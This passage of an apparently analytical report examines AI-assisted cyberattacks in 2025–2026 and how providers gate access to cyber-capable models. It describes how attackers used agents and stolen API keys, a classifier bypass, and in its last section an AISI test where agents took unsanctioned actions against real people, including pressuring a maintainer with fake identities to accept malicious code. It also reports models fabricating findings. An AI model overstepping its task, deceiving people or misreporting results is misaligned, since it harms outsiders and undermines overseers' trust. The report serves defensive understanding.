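| Collecting data from compromised machines | 56% |
| Disabling or avoiding defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and few used it to move through a victim's network. This may be because the models of the time were less useful at the later stages, or because many of the attackers never got into a network.

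Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the attacker's intent, skill and evasion of detection, up to 35 on how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 on the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores include potential harm and partly reflect judgements by Claude and Anthropic's safety classifiers, so they don't show that successful attacks increased by the same amount.

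Guru and colleagues argue that a wide range of techniques no longer indicates a skilled attacker. The median account used 16 techniques, which they say might have suggested a well-resourced and experienced group five years ago, because someone had to know how to use each one. A model can now supply much of that knowledge. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27) and accounted for about 7 percent of its variation. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, while a state-linked group with the maximum score of 100 used 30.

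This is good evidence that defenders shouldn't rank attackers by counting techniques, but weaker evidence about skill. The study had no comparable count for attackers from before AI, and an attacker who asked a model about a technique may not have used it successfully. Technical skill, which Claude graded from the attackers' prompts and tools, also correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28).

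Guru and colleagues found a better marker in what attackers did inside networks. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from the scoring method, which gives such activities extra weight. The researchers expect the scaffold to matter more in future because it determines how much of an attack a model can carry out without a person, which ATT&CK has no category for yet.

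### An espionage campaign in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group with the maximum score. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

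Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as starting an attack, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If each agent needed ten minutes of review for every four hours of work, one person could in principle oversee 24 agents.

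The AI's mistakes would have reduced that number. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, as defenders do when a model reports a flaw. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies, and the attackers stole data. Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't assess the damage. If a handful means five, the attackers breached about one target in six. That success rate would be useful to a spy agency with a long list of targets, though poor for an attacker who needed to breach a particular one.

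### Intrusions into Taiwanese government systems

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had stolen data from a government in Asia over four days. Dream had recovered the agents' working files but declined to name the government or share the data with Reuters. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese. The day after Dream's report, Taiwan confirmed AI-assisted attacks on its agencies, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), a Reuters story.

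The attackers used Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source agent programs, but it is unclear which model or models ran inside them. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes eight open-source models. That is probably a misunderstanding, because an expert quoted in the same article says up to eight sub-agents worked at once, and a single model can run all of them.

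TechRadar calls the attack fully autonomous, but Taiwan's digital ministry says the attackers combined manual work with help from AI agents. Cris Thomas, of the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable operator must at least have chosen the target and set the objective. The ministry's account is more believable on this point because the ministry had investigated the affected systems, though it published few details.

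According to Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, the agents searched for unknown flaws but found none they could exploit on the live systems. They got in through familiar weaknesses instead. The AI Incident Database records 85 compromised credentials and more than 2,564 stolen personnel records. The agents also scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency for flaws.

### One person against 42 organisations

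Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, so they aren't typical of misuse. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) used Claude in the spring of 2026 against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers.

The hacktivist chose the targets and directed a group of agents that gathered information, reviewed code and vetted findings. Anthropic doesn't describe any particular errors by the AI. At least 14 of the 42 organisations that the hacktivist tracked suffered a break-in. The stolen data included donor and member records, student applications (some from minors) and about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined the data with material from older breaches and published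 it on hidden websites, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

The harm in this case is mostly not financial. An attacker who wants to expose people doesn't need a buyer for the data or a victim willing to pay, so one of the 14 break-ins can be enough for the campaign to succeed.

### How attackers get their models

Criminals can buy AI tools made for crime, and Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that this underground market matured in 2025. Attackers also seek access to ordinary commercial models. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that criminals and state-linked groups pool accounts at several AI companies, sign up for new ones automatically and exploit free trials. Pooling makes it harder for a provider to stop an attack by banning one account.

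Other attackers steal API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill the customer who holds the key. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In each case Anthropic describes, the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

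A stolen API key can save a heavy user a lot of money. At the $85 that AISI paid for a long run with Claude Opus 4.6, ten runs a day would cost about $25,500 a month, billed to the victim. For someone who makes only a few runs, the greater benefit is probably hiding their identity, because the provider's records point to the key's owner.

The newest models have been harder for criminals to get. Anthropic found no cyberattacks using its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it reported in September. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but never got access. This suggests restrictions on the strongest models keep some attackers out, although Anthropic can't count misuse it failed to detect.

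Google's and Anthropic's reports contain more about how attackers obtain models than about what attackers pay or complain of. They do show that providers ban attackers' accounts, models make up results, and sellers can be dishonest. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. A criminal who bought this service could not have been sure of its quality or price and would have had no legal way to complain.

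Attackers could avoid most of these problems with an open-weight model, so their efforts to get closed models suggest that they find them better or easier to use. But the companies reporting this demand sell closed models, so they would rarely see attackers who are satisfied with open-weight ones.

### Problems of attribution

Investigators often have to infer that an attacker used AI. In its May report, Google said with high confidence that a criminal group had used AI to help find a previously unknown software flaw and write an exploit for it. The exploit's code contained tutorial-style explanations, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Google informed the software's maker and may have prevented a planned mass attack.

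These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that the flaw was a logic error, which models are better at noticing than conventional scanners. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that a model found the flaw. An attacker can also delete the comments before using the code, so their absence doesn't show that a person wrote it.

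It can be just as hard to tell who was behind an attack. Dream's evidence for a Chinese link in the Taiwan case included notes in Simplified Chinese, the form of writing used in mainland China. Hogue-Spears considers the notes one signal and thinks the choice of targets also fits mainland priorities. But the notes are weaker evidence than they would once have been, because a model can write in whatever language its user requests. Taiwan's government said only that the attack came from overseas.

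AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), another Reuters story, relays a New York Times report of 4 December about a more recent case. US officials told the newspaper they suspected hackers tied to China of using Artex, an AI hacking tool, to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and CISA declined to comment. China denies such accusations in general. The officials may have strong evidence, but Reuters's account contains none that outsiders could check.

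Investigators have also used an attack's sophistication to guess whether a state was responsible. Anthropic says this is no longer reliable, because lone attackers can now run operations that once needed a team. A stolen key can point investigators to the wrong person, and an AI attack may not involve a criminal, as when AI agents broke into Hugging Face while being tested.

Investigators who know who carried out an attack and which AI was used may still not know whether the AI made a difference. Hogue-Spears points out that conventional scanners have tested thousands of systems at machine speed for 20 years. He considers the Taiwan case new because the agents used the result of one step to choose the next. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth, but it has no control group, so it can't show how many of the hacktivist's break-ins depended on AI.

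### Faster attackers or new ones

One view is that AI mainly speeds up methods attackers already know. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and that OpenAI's models did not give them new offensive capabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) also described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. Google's earlier collection of more than 12,000 attempts to misuse AI fits this view, since many of the attempts were mundane.

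Anthropic's September report covers more capable models but also describes the attacks as familiar ones that relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing. However, the hacktivist used a flaw that nobody had documented, and a group in Changsha, China, found several unknown flaws in a major security product. AI can therefore give attackers new flaws to exploit even when the kinds of attack are familiar.

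Attackers using AI can move very quickly. In one case that Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes another attack for profit. Neither case shows how long the attacker would have taken without AI, but a security team that checks its alerts once a day has little chance of stopping a theft this fast.

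The other view is that AI brings in people who could not have carried out such attacks before. Townsend (2026) reports this concern in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, and Anthropic goes further, saying that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

Anthropic's own cases only partly support that claim. Two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates, but they studied computing, and one had interned at a security company and was looking for a job in offensive operations. The group that attacked the AI companies had already broken into hotel booking platforms. The hacktivist worked alone, but Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled that person was beforehand. These cases are good evidence that AI lets one person or a small group do a team's work, but they provide little evidence about beginners.

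The better evidence about beginners is the novice who breached 14 companies using Claude and Codex, and RAND's finding that an agent could solve its challenges with simple prompts. Company reports may understate the number of beginners because failed attempts are seldom notable enough to publish, or overstate it if beginners are worse at hiding and providers catch them more often.

AI seems both to speed up people with some skill and to enable new attackers, but the evidence for the speedup is much stronger. The speedup alone could cause a large increase in attacks. In the model by Murray and colleagues, tripling each attacker's attempts adds as much volume as tripling the number of attackers. The difference matters more to police, who would have to find three times as many people if the number of attackers tripled.

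Attackers are also giving AI more of the work. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people approved each major step. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing move from basic prompting to autonomous groups of agents. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one such system exploited flaws without human input. Patches for these flaws were already available, and organisations that had installed them would have been safe from those exploits.

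More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reported in September, a person directed every step. Autonomy lets one operator attack more victims at once, but the damage to each victim depends on what the attacker gains access to and how they want to use it.

### Whether attacks have become more frequent

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) concluded that AI's effect on how often attacks happen was unknown. Company reports published since then describe faster and more autonomous attacks, but they don't establish that effect because they include only cases that someone detected and chose to report.

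General counts of attacks don't show whether AI has led to more of them. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, 6 percent more than in 2024, according to AsiaOne. To determine how much of that increase, if any, AI caused, investigators would need to know which attacks used AI and how many of those would have happened anyway.

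Counts of exploited flaws also don't measure how many victims there are, so they would miss an increase in attacks on flaws that attackers already use. They leave out attacks that use stolen passwords, which appear in many of Anthropic's cases. If AI mainly makes small organisations worth attacking, many of the additional attacks would hit victims who rarely have the staff to investigate a break-in or recognise that an AI agent was responsible.

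## Who is allowed to use the strongest models

Anyone who wants to use the newest closed models for hacking work, including defenders, needs permission from the companies that run them. Anthropic and OpenAI each sell the public a version that blocks much of this work, and give a less restricted version to customers who prove who they are and what they do. Both companies changed the details of these arrangements several times during 2026 as defenders complained, models improved and, in June, the US government intervened.

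### Fable, Mythos and the four categories of cyber use

Anthropic builds Claude Fable and Claude Mythos on the same underlying model, so the two differ mainly in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains Fable's safety classifiers to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
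|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
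| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, log analysis, incident response, working out what malware does | Allow |

Defenders do work in all four categories. Professional testers regularly practise evading security software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with this because attackers gain much more from it than defenders do. Penetration testing is harder to categorize because the same request can come from a criminal or from a tester with a signed contract, and a classifier has only the conversation to distinguish them. Anthropic therefore aims to block all penetration testing in Fable until it can better limit it to people it knows are legitimate.

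Which vulnerabilities Fable is allowed to find depends on what other companies' models can find. It may find a flaw that many models can find, but it should not find one that no other widely available model could. As rival models improve, more of this work should move into the low-risk category. The rule makes sense as a way to limit the extra help Fable gives attackers, but it's hard to apply in advance. Nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so a customer who starts a scan can't be sure that it will finish.

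When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead. Opus 4.8 declined very few of the Cybench attempts that Fable 5 refused outright, so the user may still get a good deal of help, though from a weaker model.

### The safety margin

Anthropic knowingly blocks some requests that it thinks are harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin: a request has to look very clearly safe before the classifiers let it through. The margin catches harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also helps when someone gets past a classifier, because a small lapse then exposes only work that was probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

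In a hypothetical example, Fable receives 10,000 cyber requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a small margin, the classifiers block 90 of the harmful requests and 200 of the harmless ones. A large margin raises those numbers to 99 and 1,000. The larger margin may be worth using if one of the nine additional harmful requests it blocks would have led to a hospital being shut down, but the 800 additional harmless requests it blocks come mostly from defenders and ordinary programmers.

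Because harmful requests are rare in this example, 69 percent of blocked requests are legitimate with the small margin and 91 percent with the large one. Even a quite accurate classifier can therefore have a high rate of mistaken blocks, and a defender's complaint about one isn't enough to conclude that the company chose badly.

Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so a block on Hugging Face's investigation in July was an error by Anthropic's own standard. Such an error is worse than refusing to help a programmer with a debugging task, because an incident responder usually has only hours to act, while the programmer can try again later. Both count as the same kind of false positive unless Anthropic gives extra weight to emergencies.

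### Verified access to Mythos

For most of 2026, Anthropic offered defenders two ways to get fewer restrictions. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the ordinary Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers (Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access), all of which include Mythos. It also acknowledged that the safeguards on the generally available models "block most cyber work".

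*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that the new three-tier programme absorbed Glasswing. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but require more identity checks and stronger security. Defense Access covers network monitoring, incident response and malware analysis, while penetration testing and red-teaming require Red Team Access. Individuals can get only Defense Access, which is open to independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. Companies can also apply through some third-party coding tools, but not for Specialized Access.

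Members accept closer monitoring in exchange for models without their filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). They must also let Anthropic retain their data, according to the Korean summary. A tester who works on a client's confidential systems may therefore need the client's agreement before using Mythos.

Defense Access users also have until 15 December to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys. Attackers ran several of the year's campaigns on stolen keys, and a stolen key for a less restricted model would be worth much more to them. But many automated tools connect to a model through an API key, so a small team may have to rebuild part of its setup to comply.

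### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as checking reported flaws, reviewing code and responding to incidents, and OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most security teams. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, red-teaming and exploit development. A November help page from OpenAI lists what each tier changes:

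| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

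A Blue user must therefore choose between the newest general-purpose models with standard safeguards and older models with fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue users the reduced refusals for Astra. Until it does, Blue gives defenders less than it did in August, when it covered GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading general-purpose model OpenAI sold.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms a login. Anyone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may never get the account back. In August, OpenAI said it would require these keys from 1 September, but it later gave existing users until 1 October, according to its help page.

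When an organisation applies, OpenAI also considers how much it could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved companies have to turn on the special access for particular employees or projects, and they can't resell it or use it in products for customers unless they join a separate partner programme. OpenAI monitors how members use the models and requires them to accept legal terms about authorised work. It also urges them to use an automatic reviewer that can stop an agent before it takes a risky action.

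Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that only selected Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first, with the rest to follow. According to Shao, OpenAI limited the release because the model could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands. Google similarly offers vetted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without cyber safeguards.

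The extra approval gives users a clearly more capable model. Bot Mutiny reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1 percent. With the same research tools, GPT-6 Cyber developed exploits for 948 Linux flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol for only 166, though part of that gap may come from refusals.

### Filters and refusals trained into the model

When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, it also published a test of how much difference they make. OpenAI measured how often each model completed a set of advanced cyber requests, such as developing chains of exploits and gaining wider permissions on a machine.

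| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the filters that run outside the model and screen requests. Out of 1,000 requests like these, Sol would complete 15 with the filters and 20 without them. It wouldn't complete the other 980, mostly because OpenAI trained it to decline such work. The filters could still be effective despite the small difference, because they may block nearly all the requests that the model would decline anyway.

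A provider can switch off a filter for one account in moments, because the filter is separate from the model. A trained refusal is part of the model's parameters, so changing it usually takes further training. This is why OpenAI had to make GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red customers instead of just removing Sol's filters. Trained refusals also give some protection if an attacker takes over a Blue account, because the model would still decline the most dangerous work.

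Filters seem to matter more for less extreme requests. Sol scored much higher on Cybench with the verified account that Kassianik and colleagues used, whereas Blue made almost no difference in OpenAI's test. These results are consistent if filters caused most of the refusals on training challenges and the model itself declined openly offensive requests. A defender who mainly analyses malware or reviews code might therefore gain a lot from Blue.

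The improvement from 57.3 to 95 percent compounds over a real job, which takes many requests. If a job takes five requests and each independently has the same chance of being completed, GPT-5.5-Cyber would complete all five about 6 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 77 percent. Real refusals probably cluster on certain subjects, so the older model would complete some jobs without refusing and never finish others.

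OpenAI designed and ran the test itself to measure the reduction in refusals. The completion rate measures whether a model responds to the request, so a high score doesn't mean the exploit works. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to the model's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. A team that mostly writes reports for developers might do better with Sol under Blue access than with the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber.

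### Complaints and adjustments

Defenders had been asking for looser safeguards for months. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Even vetted researchers met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had made for them, and OpenAI says it trained the next version to address this. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, had early access to that version and said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum and spend more time checking findings. OpenAI chose his comment for its announcement, so it probably shows the model at its best.

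The companies don't deny that they block legitimate work. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5. Anthropic argues that this caution let it offer the model's other abilities to everyone without waiting for safeguards that could tell a penetration tester from a criminal.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It added that the safeguards had to be both strong and precise, and that this was a major challenge. A week later it released Fable 5. Over the previous month, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. The classifiers it released were strong, but their wide safety margin shows that they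 weren't yet precise.

Fable has since become less restrictive. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cyber requests and about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, with blocks down 55 percent overall. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cyber work, so a more precise classifier helps customers most in that area.

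On these figures, a developer whose work Fable 5.1 interrupted ten times a month would be interrupted four times with Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, nearly all the blocks it removed were mistakes, and more than half of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks had fallen on harmless requests. Anthropic may instead have given up a little protection. To find out, outsiders would need to test both versions on the same harmful requests.

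### The suspension of June 2026

Vetting doesn't guarantee that a model will stay available, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

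The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including US citizens and the defenders it had vetted for Glasswing. Anthropic's older models stayed available. *Redeploying Fable 5* says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic says weaker models could do the same work.

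Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day for users worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Many subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, then had to buy credits. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners in the US and abroad.

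The public was without Fable 5 for more than 18 days, while a cloud service that promises 99.9 percent availability can be down for less than nine hours a year. But few customers had probably come to depend on the model within three days of its release, so the same order would do much more harm to companies that had used a model for a year. Sobhan reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so choosing a different US supplier might not have avoided the problem.

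Companies that use AI may also have to prepare for narrower orders. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish AI users' nationality. If a ten-person security team has three foreign members, such controls would let the other seven keep working under an order like June's. The company would then have to assign work by nationality, which many countries' employment laws restrict.

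Anthropic also accepted more mistaken blocks to bring the model back. It trained a new classifier in response to the Amazon report, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government's action therefore deprived defenders of the model and then made it less useful to them when it returned.

To make another sudden order less likely, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to new models and their safeguards for testing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating bypasses from zero to four. A bypass's rating depends on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily attackers can discover it. Anthropic hopes these ratings will give governments an agreed basis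 for deciding when to act.

A bypass that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools scores zero on this scale. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. Measuring against existing tools avoids panic over trivial lapses, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards lower the scores of bypasses at other companies. If several models will help with the same dangerous task, each developer can say that its own lapse added nothing, though a government may reasonably care about the combined effect.

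### Governments and foreign customers

Access to Mythos spread beyond the US at first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported in early June that the new organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. An agency like ENISA can share what it learns with many governments, so the number of organisations with access may understate how many defenders benefit.

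The June order made nationality a condition of access, and its effects outlasted the suspension. US organisations got Mythos 5 back first. According to the Korean summary of Anthropic's October announcement, only some verified US organisations had until then been able to use a later version, Mythos 5.1. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was widening access with US government partners, focusing on organisations that protected critical infrastructure and met strict security requirements. A foreign hospital network could have met every technical requirement and still been unable to use the model that American hospital networks were using.

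Whether a government outside the US may use a model therefore depends on both a private company and the US government. The June order, for example, put the UK's AI hackathons in doubt.

A government that is worried about losing access to a US model could run a strong open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. But K3.1 Pro comes from a Chinese company, and some governments may not trust it enough to use it on sensitive systems.

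### A small circle or many verified users

One argument for limiting access to a small circle of partners is that each added organisation raises the chance of a break-in. If each approved organisation has a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting an attacker into its account, the chance of at least one break-in during the year is about 18 percent with 200 organisations and over 99 percent with 5,000. If hardware keys and monitoring cut each organisation's risk by 90 percent, the figure for 5,000 organisations would fall to about 39 percent.

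Stronger account security can therefore make up for much of the added risk, but not all of it. Each account break-in would also do limited damage, because the attacker could use the model only until the provider noticed, and a Blue or Defense Access account would still have some restrictions. An attacker who steals a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely, so a provider can reasonably let many more people use a model through its own service than it would trust with a copy.

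The benefits of access also vary a lot between defenders. Pogorelec reports that Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox. Mozilla had spent the year using successive Claude models to remove flaws from the browser, so the remaining flaws were especially hard to find. Giving the newest model to organisations like Mozilla makes sense, because one fix protects everyone who installs the update.

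Even the favourable comparisons chosen by Mythos's developer, Anthropic, suggest that a company using a slightly older model could find most of the same flaws. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 percent, a difference of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it tried, so at least one other model had found each of the rest.

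That only helps if the other model doesn't constantly refuse the company's requests. Opus 5.5 has conservative safeguards on ordinary accounts, so an unverified customer can't reach the 81.3 percent. Extending verified access to somewhat weaker models would probably help most defenders more than joining the small group allowed to use the strongest ones. It would also be less risky, because attackers can already get open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

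Limiting access to a few organisations also affects competition. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that AI companies now help decide which security firms can use the most advanced tools. A security company that gets a model six months before its rivals can build products they can't match. Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to favour large customers, who pay more and are easier to vet. Publishing requirements that any applicant can meet would reduce the influence of lobbying, and the October tiers are a step towards doing so.

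But broad verified access can still exclude people who work alone. OpenAI reserves Red for approved organisations, and Anthropic does the same with Red Team Access. A freelance penetration tester can therefore use both companies' defensive tiers, but not their models for the main part of the job. The rule is easy to enforce and keeps out criminals with false identities, who can pose as freelancers more easily than as established firms. It also gives testing companies an advantage over independent testers unrelated to skill.

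Small organisations that don't do their own security work need indirect access to strong models, through a product or a service company. Pogorelec notes that companies with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code scanner, without joining the verification programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which OpenAI puts its models into the products and services of partners including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

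Customers with indirect access don't have to apply for access, use a security key or build a scaffold. Indirect access also limits misuse, because customers get a list of findings or a managed service instead of a model that will answer any request. But they pay the supplier's margin and can use the model only for what the product does. Large suppliers may also concentrate on large clients, and a town's water utility may not be able to afford any supplier.

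The main problem for such organisations is a lack of money and staff. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and that defenders of infrastructure and open-source software were badly short of resources. It launched a programme that sends engineers as well as models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. A utility with no security staff probably needs an engineer on site more than permission to use a stronger model.

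## Trust in AI agents and their providers

A company with permission to use a strong model still has to decide whether to run it on its own systems. That decision depends on whether the company trusts the model's output to be true, an agent to stay within its authorised task, and the provider to keep the company's data safe and the service running.

| Kind of trust | What a defender risks | What an attacker risks |
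|---|---|---|
| The output is true | Wasted staff time, or a missed attack | Failed attempts, usually with other targets left to try |
| The agent stays within its task | Harm to its own systems or to outsiders, and a breach of contract or law | Exposure, or harm to its own equipment |
| The provider keeps data and service safe | A leak of flaws it hasn't repaired, or loss of the tool in an emergency | A closed account, and evidence in the provider's records |

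Staff can test a reported flaw before acting on it, although this takes a lot of time, as AISI's engineers found when checking an AI's code review. But an agent that leaves its authorised task may do damage before anyone reads the log. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that this can happen even at organisations that specialise in AI.

### AISI's July test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer,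 who refused the code.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

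AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and by alert people rather than a technical barrier. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

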